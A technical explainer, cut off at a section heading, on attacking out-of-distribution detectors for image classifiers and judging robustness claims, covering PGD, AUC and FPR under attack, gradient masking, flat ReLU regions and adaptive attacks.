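# Attacking out-of-distribution detectors and judging claims that they are robust

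## Out-of-distribution detectors and the attacks made on them

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of the classes in its training data. A classifier that has learned ten kinds of animals and vehicles will also give one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs beside the classifier and separates in-distribution inputs, the kind the model learned to handle, from out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of its classes. When the detector flags an input as OOD, the system can call a person or fall back to a safe state. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a benchmark of 21 detectors, gives the example of a food-sorting line on which unexpected foreign material turns up.

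Almost every detector reduces the input $x$ to a single number, the detection score $s(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. Here a high score always means "looks in-distribution", so the detector accepts $x$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise. (Some papers use the opposite sign, for instance because their score is a distance. Their numbers appear below with the sign turned round.)

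A detector may work well on ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool on purpose. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a mailbox picture whose pixels are changed slightly, so that a traffic-sign system accepts it as in-distribution and classifies it as a speed limit sign.

### How detectors compute their scores

The simplest scores use only the classifier's output. For $K$ classes the network computes $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

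$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}.$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities, $s(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$. It ranges from $1/K$, when all classes are equally probable, to 1. The hope is that unfamiliar pictures produce more even probabilities and so a lower MSP.

The energy score, $s(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, depends on both the overall level of the logits and the differences between them, whereas MSP depends only on the differences. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.98 and an energy score of 5.02. Adding 10 to all three leaves the MSP at 0.98 but raises the energy score to 15.02. The overall level of the logits tends to be higher for familiar inputs.

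The Mahalanobis score looks one layer further back, at the feature vector $z$ that the network computes just before the logits. From the training data one estimates a mean feature vector $\mu_k$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is minus the distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = -\min_k \,(z-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, first adjusts each class distance by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

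A detector can also have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The network then has $K+1$ outputs, the last meaning "none of these", and the score is $s(x) = 1 - p_{K+1}(x)$. The training set has to include OOD images as examples of the extra class. Chen and colleagues' ATOM is a detector of this type.

Outlier exposure (OE) also trains on OOD images but adds no class. It takes a large auxiliary set of pictures, commonly the 80 Million Tiny Images collection with the in-distribution data filtered out, and trains the classifier to be unconfident on them. In the form that Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, write down, with training images $x_i$, their labels $y_i$ and auxiliary images $z_j$, the loss is

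$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z_j).$$

The first sum is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all $K$ probabilities are equal on the auxiliary images, and the weight $\kappa$ is usually 1. At test time the detector is plain MSP again. The test images come from different datasets than the auxiliary images, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

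### The perturbation ball and projected gradient descent

An attack needs a rule about how much it may change. The usual rule limits every pixel separately. Take an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. For the CIFAR-10 dataset, small colour photographs in ten classes, $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$. The perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is

$$B(x,\varepsilon) = \{\,u : |u_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le u_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

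Geometrically, this is a box, cut off where pixels would leave the valid range. With the common choice $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$, a pixel at 0.50 can move between about 0.47 and 0.53, and a pixel at 0.99 can rise only to 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on CIFAR-10 and describe the changes as hardly visible.

The standard way to search this ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. To raise the score of an image $x$, PGD proceeds as follows.

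1. Start at a point $x_0$ in the ball, either $x$ itself or a random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, $g_t = \nabla s(x_t)$. Its sign at each pixel tells whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the score.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, to $x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$.
4. Project back into the ball: set any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. The result is $x_{t+1}$.
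5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the highest-scoring point found.

To lower a score, the attack subtracts in step 3 instead of adding, and keeps the lowest-scoring point in step 5. The fast gradient sign method is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues take 40 steps of 1/255 from a random start in a ball of radius 8/255. Crossing the ball takes 16 such steps, so the search has enough steps to change direction if it starts out the wrong way.

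Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient moves the image as far as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero does not move it. PGD is also a local search, so it is not guaranteed to end at the highest score in the ball.

### Two directions of attack

An attacker can try to cause either of two errors. Raising the score of an OOD image makes the detector accept it, as in the mailbox example, while lowering the score of an in-distribution image causes a false alarm. Papers differ in which error they test, so their numbers may measure different things.

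Chen et al. and Bitterwolf et al. perturb only OOD images. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) do the same in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* and explain why. An OOD image is far in meaning from every class, so an imperceptible change should never make it acceptable as in-distribution. The right answer is less clear for a perturbed in-distribution image. The detector should accept the image if the perturbation looks like camera noise, but some other perturbation might be so atypical that flagging the image is correct. They add that making a classifier robust around in-distribution images is known to reduce its accuracy.

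Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, disagree. They argue that even a perturbation of 8/255 does not perceptibly change an image, so a detector should give the same answer before and after the attack, whether the image is in-distribution or OOD. They criticize earlier evaluations for, among other faults, leaving in-distribution data unattacked, and they plot results for attacks on in-distribution images only, on OOD images only, and on both at once. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also attack both kinds of image, arguing that a detector that flags every attacked in-distribution image raises many needless alarms. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), the newest of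 these papers, reports attacks that lower in-distribution scores ("PGD-min") separately from attacks that raise OOD scores ("PGD-max").

The right choice seems to depend on the use. If a person reviews flagged inputs, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while an accepted OOD input may cause an accident. Attacks that cause false alarms also matter where an attacker could flood the reviewer with them until somebody switches the detector off. The measures below follow the more common practice of perturbing only OOD inputs.

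### Measuring detection with and without an attack

Let $X$ be a random in-distribution input and $Z$ a random unperturbed OOD input. The clean AUC is the probability that the detector ranks them correctly:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big(s(X) > s(Z)\big).$$

The letters stand for "area under the curve", since the same number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (hence AUROC in many papers). A value of 1 means perfect separation and 1/2 is no better than guessing. At 0, every OOD input scores higher than every in-distribution input. The worst-case AUC replaces each OOD input by the highest-scoring point in its perturbation ball:

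$$\mathrm{WCAUC} = \Pr\Big(s(X) > \max_{z' \in B(Z,\varepsilon)} s(z')\Big).$$

The maximum is taken inside the probability, so the attacker can choose the most effective perturbation for each image but cannot choose the image. Meinke and colleagues point out that letting the attacker also choose the image would make the measure useless, because a single OOD image with a high score would bring it close to zero.

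For networks of practical size, computing that maximum exactly is out of reach, so what people report are bounds on either side of it. An attack finds some point $\hat z$ in the ball around $Z$. The adversarial AUC is

$$\mathrm{AAUC} = \Pr\big(s(X) > s(\hat z)\big),$$

and because $s(\hat z)$ cannot exceed the true maximum, the AAUC cannot be lower than the worst-case AUC. From the other side, one can sometimes prove a limit $\bar s(Z)$ that no point in the ball exceeds. The guaranteed AUC is

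$$\mathrm{GAUC} = \Pr\big(s(X) > \bar s(Z)\big),$$

and it cannot be higher than the worst-case AUC. Together, $\mathrm{GAUC} \le \mathrm{WCAUC} \le \mathrm{AAUC}$. Where no useful limit is available, Meinke and colleagues enter a GAUC of 0, which records a missing proof and is no evidence that the detector is weak.

To see how the three numbers relate, suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and there are two OOD inputs, A and B. There are six ways to pair an in-distribution input with an OOD input, and each AUC is the share of these pairs in which the in-distribution input scores higher.

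| | Score of A | Score of B | Correct pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 of 6 | clean AUC = 1 |
| After the attack | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5 of 6 | AAUC = 5/6 |
| Proven limit | 0.85 | 0.75 | 3 of 6 | GAUC = 1/2 |

The attack raises A above the in-distribution input at 0.6, so one pair is ranked wrongly. Under the proven limits, only the input at 0.9 is certain to score above A, and only those at 0.9 and 0.8 are certain to score above B. The true worst-case AUC is therefore 5/6, 2/3 or 1/2, and these scores don't determine which. Much of the doubt comes from B. The attack left B at 0.5, perhaps because no point in its ball scores higher, or perhaps because the attack missed a point scoring up to 0.75.

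The other common measure is the false positive rate (FPR). Choose the threshold $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The FPR is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as well:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr\big(s(Z) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{worst-case } \mathrm{FPR} = \Pr\Big(\max_{z' \in B(Z,\varepsilon)} s(z') \ge \tau\Big).$$

With only three in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so $\tau = 0.6$. The clean FPR is then 0, the attack raises it to 1/2, and the proven limits do not rule out 1. Because a lower FPR is better, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case FPR, whereas it gives an upper bound on the worst-case AUC. With either metric, a weak attack makes the detector look better than it is.

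The FPR usually degrades severely before the AUC does, because an OOD input only has to score above the low end of the in-distribution scores to count as a false positive. When Stoica and colleagues perturb OOD images by just 2/255, MSP on CIFAR-10 still has an AUC of 57.81%, but its FPR is 92.59%.

The formulas above cautiously count a tie as a failure. Other evaluations count it as half a success, which can hide a detector's collapse. For example, Chen and colleagues include a detector called ROWL, whose score is always 0 or 1. Under attack, it accepts 99.98% of OOD images on CIFAR-10, yet its AUC is 49.49%, close to guessing. That AUC makes sense only if nearly all pairs are tied and each tie counts as half a success. If ties counted as failures, it would be near 0.

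### What attacks do to undefended detectors

Detectors with no defence against perturbation fail almost completely under attack. Chen and colleagues attacked several of them on CIFAR-10 with the 40-step PGD described above and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. Without an attack, outlier exposure has an FPR of 3.66%, well below the 50.54% of an ordinary classifier with MSP. The attack raises outlier exposure's FPR to 99.94%.

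A milder test in the same paper makes 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image, using ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects at five strengths, and keeps the version that scores highest. This test needs no gradients, yet it raises the FPR of outlier exposure to 56.25%.

To test whether these networks were too small, Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used a large vision transformer. It was pre-trained on a far bigger image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, which makes detection hard because the two datasets look alike. With the Mahalanobis score, the model reached a clean AUC of 97.98%, above a human benchmark of about 96%.

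Fort then perturbed images along the gradient of the score in both directions. This gave an in-distribution picture of a crab a typical OOD score, and an OOD picture of an airplane a confidently in-distribution one. Changing 128 OOD images by at most 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file, lowered the AUC to 41.33%. With the relative Mahalanobis score, the AUC fell only to 71.84%. Fort ran the attack for 30 steps and interpolated the score at a perturbation of 1/255. An attack limited to changes of that size from the start might well have lowered the AUC further, so these results show the relative score's advantage only against this attack.

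The table collects results in which only the OOD images are perturbed. All are for detectors that nobody had trained to resist attacks.

| Work | Detector | In-distribution data | ε | Clean AUC (%) | AUC under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MSP | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.79 | 13.82 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.30 | 12.47 |
| Chen and colleagues | Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98.82 | 0.34 |
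| Meinke and colleagues | Outlier exposure | Animal classes from ImageNet (OOD: flowers) | 0.01 | 96.9 | 0.2 |
| Fort | MSP, vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Fort | Mahalanobis, vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Fort | CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 94.68 | below 10 |
| Stoica and colleagues | MSP | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | not given | 3.76 |
| Stoica and colleagues | Energy | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | not given | 3.24 |

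Newer measurements agree with the older results of Chen and colleagues and of Fort. The figures from Stoica and colleagues date from May 2026, and the corresponding FPR is 99.99% for both scores. Their networks are small and use the common ResNet-18 design, so the results show that the weakness persists in standard detectors but provide little evidence about the largest current models. *RODEO* (2025) reports results for a bigger network, a vision transformer with MSP, which has clean AUCs of 99.5% and 95.1% in two settings and 0.0% in both under PGD.

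Attacking in-distribution images also works, though less consistently. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues reduced MSP to 27.89% by lowering in-distribution scores, compared with 3.76% by raising OOD scores. With the energy score on CIFAR-100, lowering in-distribution scores was the stronger attack, reaching 2.11% compared with 5.23% for raising OOD scores.

Li and colleagues report much smaller drops, although they attack both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs at 8/255. Under PGD, their undefended Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 falls from 96.84% to 73.58%, and a detector that uses the entropy of the class probabilities falls from 91.59% to 48.00%. A weaker attack is a more likely explanation for the smaller drops than an improvement in detectors by 2025. Li and colleagues ran 10 steps of attacks from a general-purpose toolbox, and such attacks normally try to change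 the classifier's label rather than move the detection score.

For detectors built on models that link images and text, robustness to noise can be mistaken for robustness to attack. CLIP, the best-known of these models, measures how well an image matches a phrase. Fort's version of the detector takes the image's best match among words for the in-distribution classes and subtracts its best match among words for the OOD classes. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) finds CLIP-based detection relatively robust to bounded image noise, but it tested this with common corruptions, which were not chosen to fool the detector. When Fort used the gradient of the score to choose the perturbation, CLIP's performance fell the most of all the methods in Fort's study.

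Ordinary PGD is usually a strong enough attack for testing an undefended detector, because it drives the AUC so close to 0 that a better attack could hardly lower it further. Detectors trained to resist attacks, such as ATOM, keep a much higher AUC under the same 40 steps. Some of that higher AUC may be due to real robustness, and some to gradient masking, where harmful inputs exist in the ball but the gradients do not help to find them.

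## Why gradients vanish around out-of-distribution inputs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They objected that a defence that masks gradients hides the directions in which the model is sensitive without making it less sensitive. An attacker who finds those directions another way can still fool the model.

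### Gradient masking in classifiers

Most of what researchers know about masking comes from classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper distinguishes three kinds:

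- **Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect, because the defence contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. One defence replaced each pixel value by a string of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 became 1111110000.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices when they process an image, for instance by switching off random units. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
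- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very deep computation. One defence ran each image through a long clean-up loop before classifying it, and the gradient through the loop was too small or too large to use.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence, but training can also produce masking unintentionally. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand one-step attacks of size 16/255. The classifier got 77% of images right after a one-step attack of size 8/255, but none after 25 steps of PGD at the same size. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks and found that it rose sharply close to the image and soon fell again, so a single long step overshot the peak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"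 Defense* (2024) describes another form of masking, in which the loss surface has so many spikes that gradient descent gets stuck in local minima.

In these two cases the gradient is a poor guide but not zero, so PGD still moves, and smaller steps or a smoothed loss may get it to a harmful input. Around OOD inputs the gradient can be exactly zero, and then PGD does not move.

### Why a detector can be flat where a classifier cannot

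A flat region is a part of input space where the score is constant, so its gradient is exactly zero. Such regions arise easily in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU receives a number $a$, its pre-activation, and outputs $\max(0, a)$. When $a$ is negative, the unit is off, meaning that it outputs 0 and a small change to $a$ does not affect the output. If every unit in a layer is off, the later layers receive only zeros, so the network produces the same logits for all such pictures.

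An accurate classifier's output cannot be flat across the region its own data occupies, because every image there would get the same label and a ten-class classifier could be right about only one of its classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a model that predicts well is "unlikely to be completely flat" over the whole perturbation ball of an in-distribution image.

On auxiliary OOD images, however, outlier exposure trains the network to output the same uniform probabilities whatever the image shows. The network meets this target exactly if every unit in its last hidden layer outputs zero on these images and its output layer has equal biases. This is probably easier to learn than balancing the logits separately for each of millions of unrelated images.

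Outlier exposure constrains the score only at the auxiliary images themselves. The score's gradients often remain usable, which is why ordinary PGD defeats this method. Training against attacks encourages a flat score more strongly. For example, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) replaces each auxiliary image with the most confident point that PGD finds in the ball around it, and trains the network to be unconfident there. In the version that Bitterwolf and colleagues train, PGD starts from the auxiliary image itself.

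A network can reduce this loss in two ways. It can lower its confidence throughout the ball, as the designer wants, or it can become flat around the starting point, so that the training attack fails to find the confident points that remain further out. The loss is equally low in both cases. Gomes mentions that other researchers have likened the second outcome in classifiers to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training objective without doing what the objective was meant to achieve.

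### The gradient of a confidence score

The effect of a switched-off layer follows from the formula for the gradient. Taking the logarithm of the softmax probability of class $k$ gives

$$\log p_k = f_k - \log \sum_l e^{f_l}.$$

Differentiate with respect to the pixels. The second term contributes

$$\nabla \log \sum_l e^{f_l} = \frac{\sum_l e^{f_l}\,\nabla f_l}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} = \sum_l p_l \nabla f_l,$$

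and therefore

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla f_k - \sum_l p_l \nabla f_l = \sum_{l \ne k} p_l\,(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_l).$$

To raise the probability of class $k$, the attack has to raise its logit relative to those of the other classes, especially the ones that currently have the most probability. An attack on MSP follows the gradient of $p_k$ for whichever class $k$ is currently most probable. In exact arithmetic, it makes no difference whether the attack maximizes $p_k$ or $\log p_k$, because $\nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k$ has the same sign as $\nabla \log p_k$ at every pixel.

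Low confidence does not make this gradient zero. If all $K$ probabilities equal $1/K$, the gradient is $\nabla f_k$ minus the average gradient of all the logits, which is usually a direction an attack can follow.

Now suppose that the logits depend on the pixels only through a ReLU layer with pre-activations $a_j(x)$ and outputs $h_j = \max(0, a_j)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f_l = \sum_{j\,:\,a_j > 0} \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial h_j}\, \nabla a_j .$$

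Only the units that are on appear in the sum. If every unit is off, the sum is empty and $\nabla f_l = 0$ for every class $l$. Then $\nabla \log p_k = 0 - \sum_l p_l \cdot 0 = 0$ for every $k$. This zero is exact, so computing at higher precision would not change it.

Switching to another score does not help if that score depends on the image only through the same layer. The gradient of the energy score is $\sum_l p_l \nabla f_l$, which is also zero. If that layer produces the feature vector $z$, then $z$ is constant in the region, and so is the Mahalanobis score.

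The argument requires a layer that every path from the pixels to the score passes through. In a residual network, skip connections carry the signal around many of the layers, so switching off one of those layers doesn't necessarily make the gradient zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues use plain stacks of convolutional, affine and ReLU layers, in which any single layer can block the gradient.

### Saturation and floating-point rounding

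Gradients can also vanish when the softmax saturates, meaning that one probability $p_k$ comes very close to 1. Every other $p_l$ is then close to 0, so the last form of the formula shows that $\nabla \log p_k$ must be tiny. The logits still respond to the pixels, unlike when a layer is switched off.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it. Suppose there are two classes, $k$ and $l$, with $k$ in the lead, and the computer uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. The gradient is $\nabla \log p_k = (1 - p_k)\nabla f_k - p_l \nabla f_l$. The coefficient $1 - p_k$ rounds to zero once the gap between the two logits exceeds about 17, while $p_l$ stays above zero until the gap reaches roughly 100. Between these gaps, only the $\nabla f_l$ term remains, so the sign may be wrong at many pixels. Above roughly 100, the whole gradient is zero.

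Defensive distillation, an early defence for classifiers, owed its apparent success to large logits. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, then removes the division at test time. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that for $T = 100$, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. Logits this large make the gradient so small that it rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, as they explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). An existing attack succeeded on 0.45% of images. After Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again and made two other minor changes, it succeeded on 96.4%.

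*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Its gradient was zero at almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate result. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traced the rounding error to the gap between the two largest logits and derived a scaling factor that keeps the error small.

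*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that gradient masking weakened every iterative attack that used the usual cross-entropy loss on ResNet-20, a small network. Under one of these attacks, the network kept 16% accuracy even at $\varepsilon = 255/255$, where the attacker may replace the entire image.

How much saturation hinders an attack depends on the detector's score and the direction of the attack. Raising the MSP of an OOD image with nearly equal class probabilities starts far from saturation, while lowering the MSP of a confidently classified in-distribution image starts close to it. If the detector has an extra class for OOD inputs, an attack on a well-recognized OOD image also starts near saturation, because $p_{K+1}$ is close to 1 and the score $1 - p_{K+1}$ may round to exactly 0.

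Rescaling the logits fixes saturation because the logits still contain the information. It doesn't help when a layer is switched off, because the gradient is then zero, and dividing zero by any constant still gives zero.

### A toy detector with a hidden slope

A small example shows how badly PGD can fail when the gradient is exactly zero. Take one OOD image with 3,072 pixel values, all between 0.01 and 0.99, and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For a point $x'$ in the perturbation ball, let $r$ be the sum of the pixel shifts, $r = \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)$. Suppose that the detection score in this ball is

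$$s(x') = \sigma\big(-3 + 0.25 \max(0,\, r - 3)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

A network could compute this with a single hidden ReLU that adds up the pixel values and outputs zero until their total has risen by 3.

| Point in the ball | $r$ | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0.047 | exactly 0 |
| Every pixel raised by 0.001 | 3.07 | 0.048 | positive at every pixel |
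| Every pixel raised by 0.005 | 15.36 | 0.52 | positive at every pixel |
| Brightest allowed image, every pixel raised by 0.01 | 30.72 | 0.98 | positive at every pixel |

Once $r$ exceeds 3, the attack is easy. The gradient is positive everywhere, so PGD brightens every pixel at every step, and all of them reach their upper limits after ten steps of 0.002. But when PGD starts from the original image, the gradient is zero, so no step changes the image and $r$ never exceeds 3. The attack's highest score is 0.047 whether it runs for 40 steps or 40,000.

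The usual advice is to restart from random points. A uniform random start shifts each pixel by an independent amount between −0.01 and 0.01, with standard deviation $0.01/\sqrt{3}$. The sum of 3,072 such shifts has mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{3}} \cdot \sqrt{3072} = 0.32.$$

The slope begins at $r = 3$, more than 9 standard deviations away. A random start has roughly a 3 in $10^{21}$ chance of reaching it, so a million restarts would almost certainly fail too.

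Raising every pixel by 0.001, a tenth of the allowed amount, is enough to reach the slope. A random start moves the average pixel five times as far, but the upward and downward shifts nearly cancel. Testing one pixel at a time doesn't reveal the slope either, because $r$ does not exceed 3 until more than 300 pixels are at their upper limits.

The mismatch grows with the size of the image. Over $d$ pixel values, the best perturbation sums to $\varepsilon d$, while the sum of a random start's perturbation has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{3d}$, which is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 672 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The same numbers hold if the hidden unit responds to a fixed pattern in which half the pixels get lighter and half get darker, instead of to overall brightness. An attacker might think of brightening the whole image, but would be unlikely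 to guess an arbitrary pattern.

Suppose that every OOD image behaves like this one and that in-distribution images score between 0.6 and 0.95. The clean AUC is 1. The attack doesn't change any scores, so the adversarial AUC is also 1. The worst-case AUC is 0, because every OOD image can be perturbed to score 0.98.

### Flat near the image and flat over the whole ball

If the toy detector's hidden unit switched on at $r = 31$ instead of $r = 3$, with nothing else changed, the score would be 0.047 throughout the ball, because no point in the ball has $r$ above 30.72. The worst-case score would then equal the original score, so this detector would be robust at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the attack's result would be correct.

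PGD cannot be used to tell the two detectors apart, because on both the gradient is zero at the original image and, for all practical purposes, at every random start. Zero gradients therefore show only that the attack has provided no information about the rest of the ball, not that a detector is masking anything.

Papernot and colleagues made the same distinction for classifiers. They regard robustness to very small perturbations alone as a form of gradient masking, and contrast it with robustness to larger, finite ones. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on perturbations of size 0.15 and attacked it at size 0.3. Attacks that used the classifier's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, but inputs crafted on a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time, so the classifier had weaknesses that the first attacks missed. When they trained at 0.3 instead, both attacks rarely succeeded,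 with rates of 0.91% and 1.31%.

Sampling gradients at more points cannot establish whether a detector's score is flat throughout the perturbation ball. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes this argument against CLEVER, a method that estimates a classifier's robustness from gradients at randomly sampled points. The paper's counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network. The resulting function changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER would give this function a high robustness estimate, although the network is as fragile as before except for any effect of the rounding. Ruling out a hidden change in the score requires either testing distant parts of the ball without relying on local gradients or proving a bound on the score within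 the ball.

Some evaluations of detectors now account for gradient masking. *HALO* (2025) proposes a detector trained for robustness and tests it with black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients, to show that its results are not merely due to masking.

### The attacker must also choose a class

Even where the gradient is not zero, a confidence score is harder to attack than a classifier's label. An attacker can make a classifier err by lowering the probability of the true class, which the attacker knows, and any other label counts as a success. To make an MSP detector accept an OOD image, the attacker has to raise one class to high confidence, and the image belongs to none of the classes. If all probabilities are equal, the gradients $\nabla \log p_k$ for the $K$ classes sum to zero, so every step that favours some classes works against others.

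PGD on the MSP score always pushes up the class that happens to be in the lead. Take three classes, A, B and C, in the same ball as before, with logits

$$f_A = 0.1 + 0.02\,r, \qquad f_B = -0.2\,r, \qquad f_C = 0.$$

At the original image, class A has the highest probability, 0.36. PGD therefore brightens the image, which raises the confidence in A to 0.67 at $r = 30.72$. If PGD had darkened the image instead, the confidence in B would have reached 0.997. The attack fails because it pursues A instead of B, even though the gradient has not vanished and is correct for A.

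Random restarts help with this obstacle, but slowly. Class B becomes the most probable class when $r$ falls below about −0.45, which happens in about 8% of random starts, so five restarts give the attack a roughly one-in-three chance of success. With a hundred or a thousand classes, the useful one may be much harder to find by chance. This problem does not arise with a detector that has an extra class, because the attacker only has to lower $p_{K+1}$, no matter which class gains.

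Meinke and colleagues suspect that this obstacle hindered their attacks on GOOD, the detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with provable limits on confidence. The gap between the attacks' results and the proven worst case was much wider for GOOD than for ProoD, Meinke and colleagues' own method. They think this is probably because an attack on GOOD has to maximize confidence in "an essentially random class".

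### Where zero gradients stopped published attacks

Bitterwolf and colleagues found flat regions when they evaluated GOOD on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They used Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size. They ran it with 5 random restarts and 500 steps, far more than the 40 steps common elsewhere. The attack still got stuck very often, because a random start of size 0.3 put the image directly into a region where the model's output was completely flat.

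Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore reduced the random start to 0.01. Most OOD images, however, already lay in flat regions, so a start close to the original image also gave a gradient of exactly zero. A third difficulty was that even when an attack found a slope, an ordinary step could move the image into another flat region, where the search ended. They changed both the starting points and the steps to address this, but still warned that their adversarial AUCs might be too high for some methods.

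Meinke and colleagues ran into the same problem in a different test, which checked whether a detector's confidence stays low far outside the range of real images. They searched for directions in which ProoD's confidence stays high. The search followed the gradient for 20,000 steps on a sphere of radius 100, then for another 20,000 at radius 1,000. The confidence eventually fell in every direction the search found.

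The search could not run on GOOD because the gradients were exactly zero in every distant region that Meinke and colleagues examined. All the pre-activations in the second-to-last layer were negative there, so this trained detector had the switched-off layer described in the derivation above. GOOD's confidence was low in every random direction they tried, but they point out that this does not guarantee low confidence in other directions.

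For perturbation balls, too, they consider vanishing gradients a bigger problem on OOD images than in ordinary classifier tests, because training makes these models flat on exactly the images under attack. They therefore evaluate with several starting points and an attack that uses no gradients.

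## Fitting the attack to the detector

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is finished, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call testing against such attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer assumes that the attacker knows the whole mechanism. They also argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough. Researchers tuned those attacks on older defences, so the attacks may well work poorly or fail on a new one.

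An attack can be adaptive and still be weak. By 2020 nearly all new defences for classifiers came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they picked from this group. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without tailoring it to the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Most of the improvement came from choosing a better function to maximize.

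### Attacking the score instead of the label

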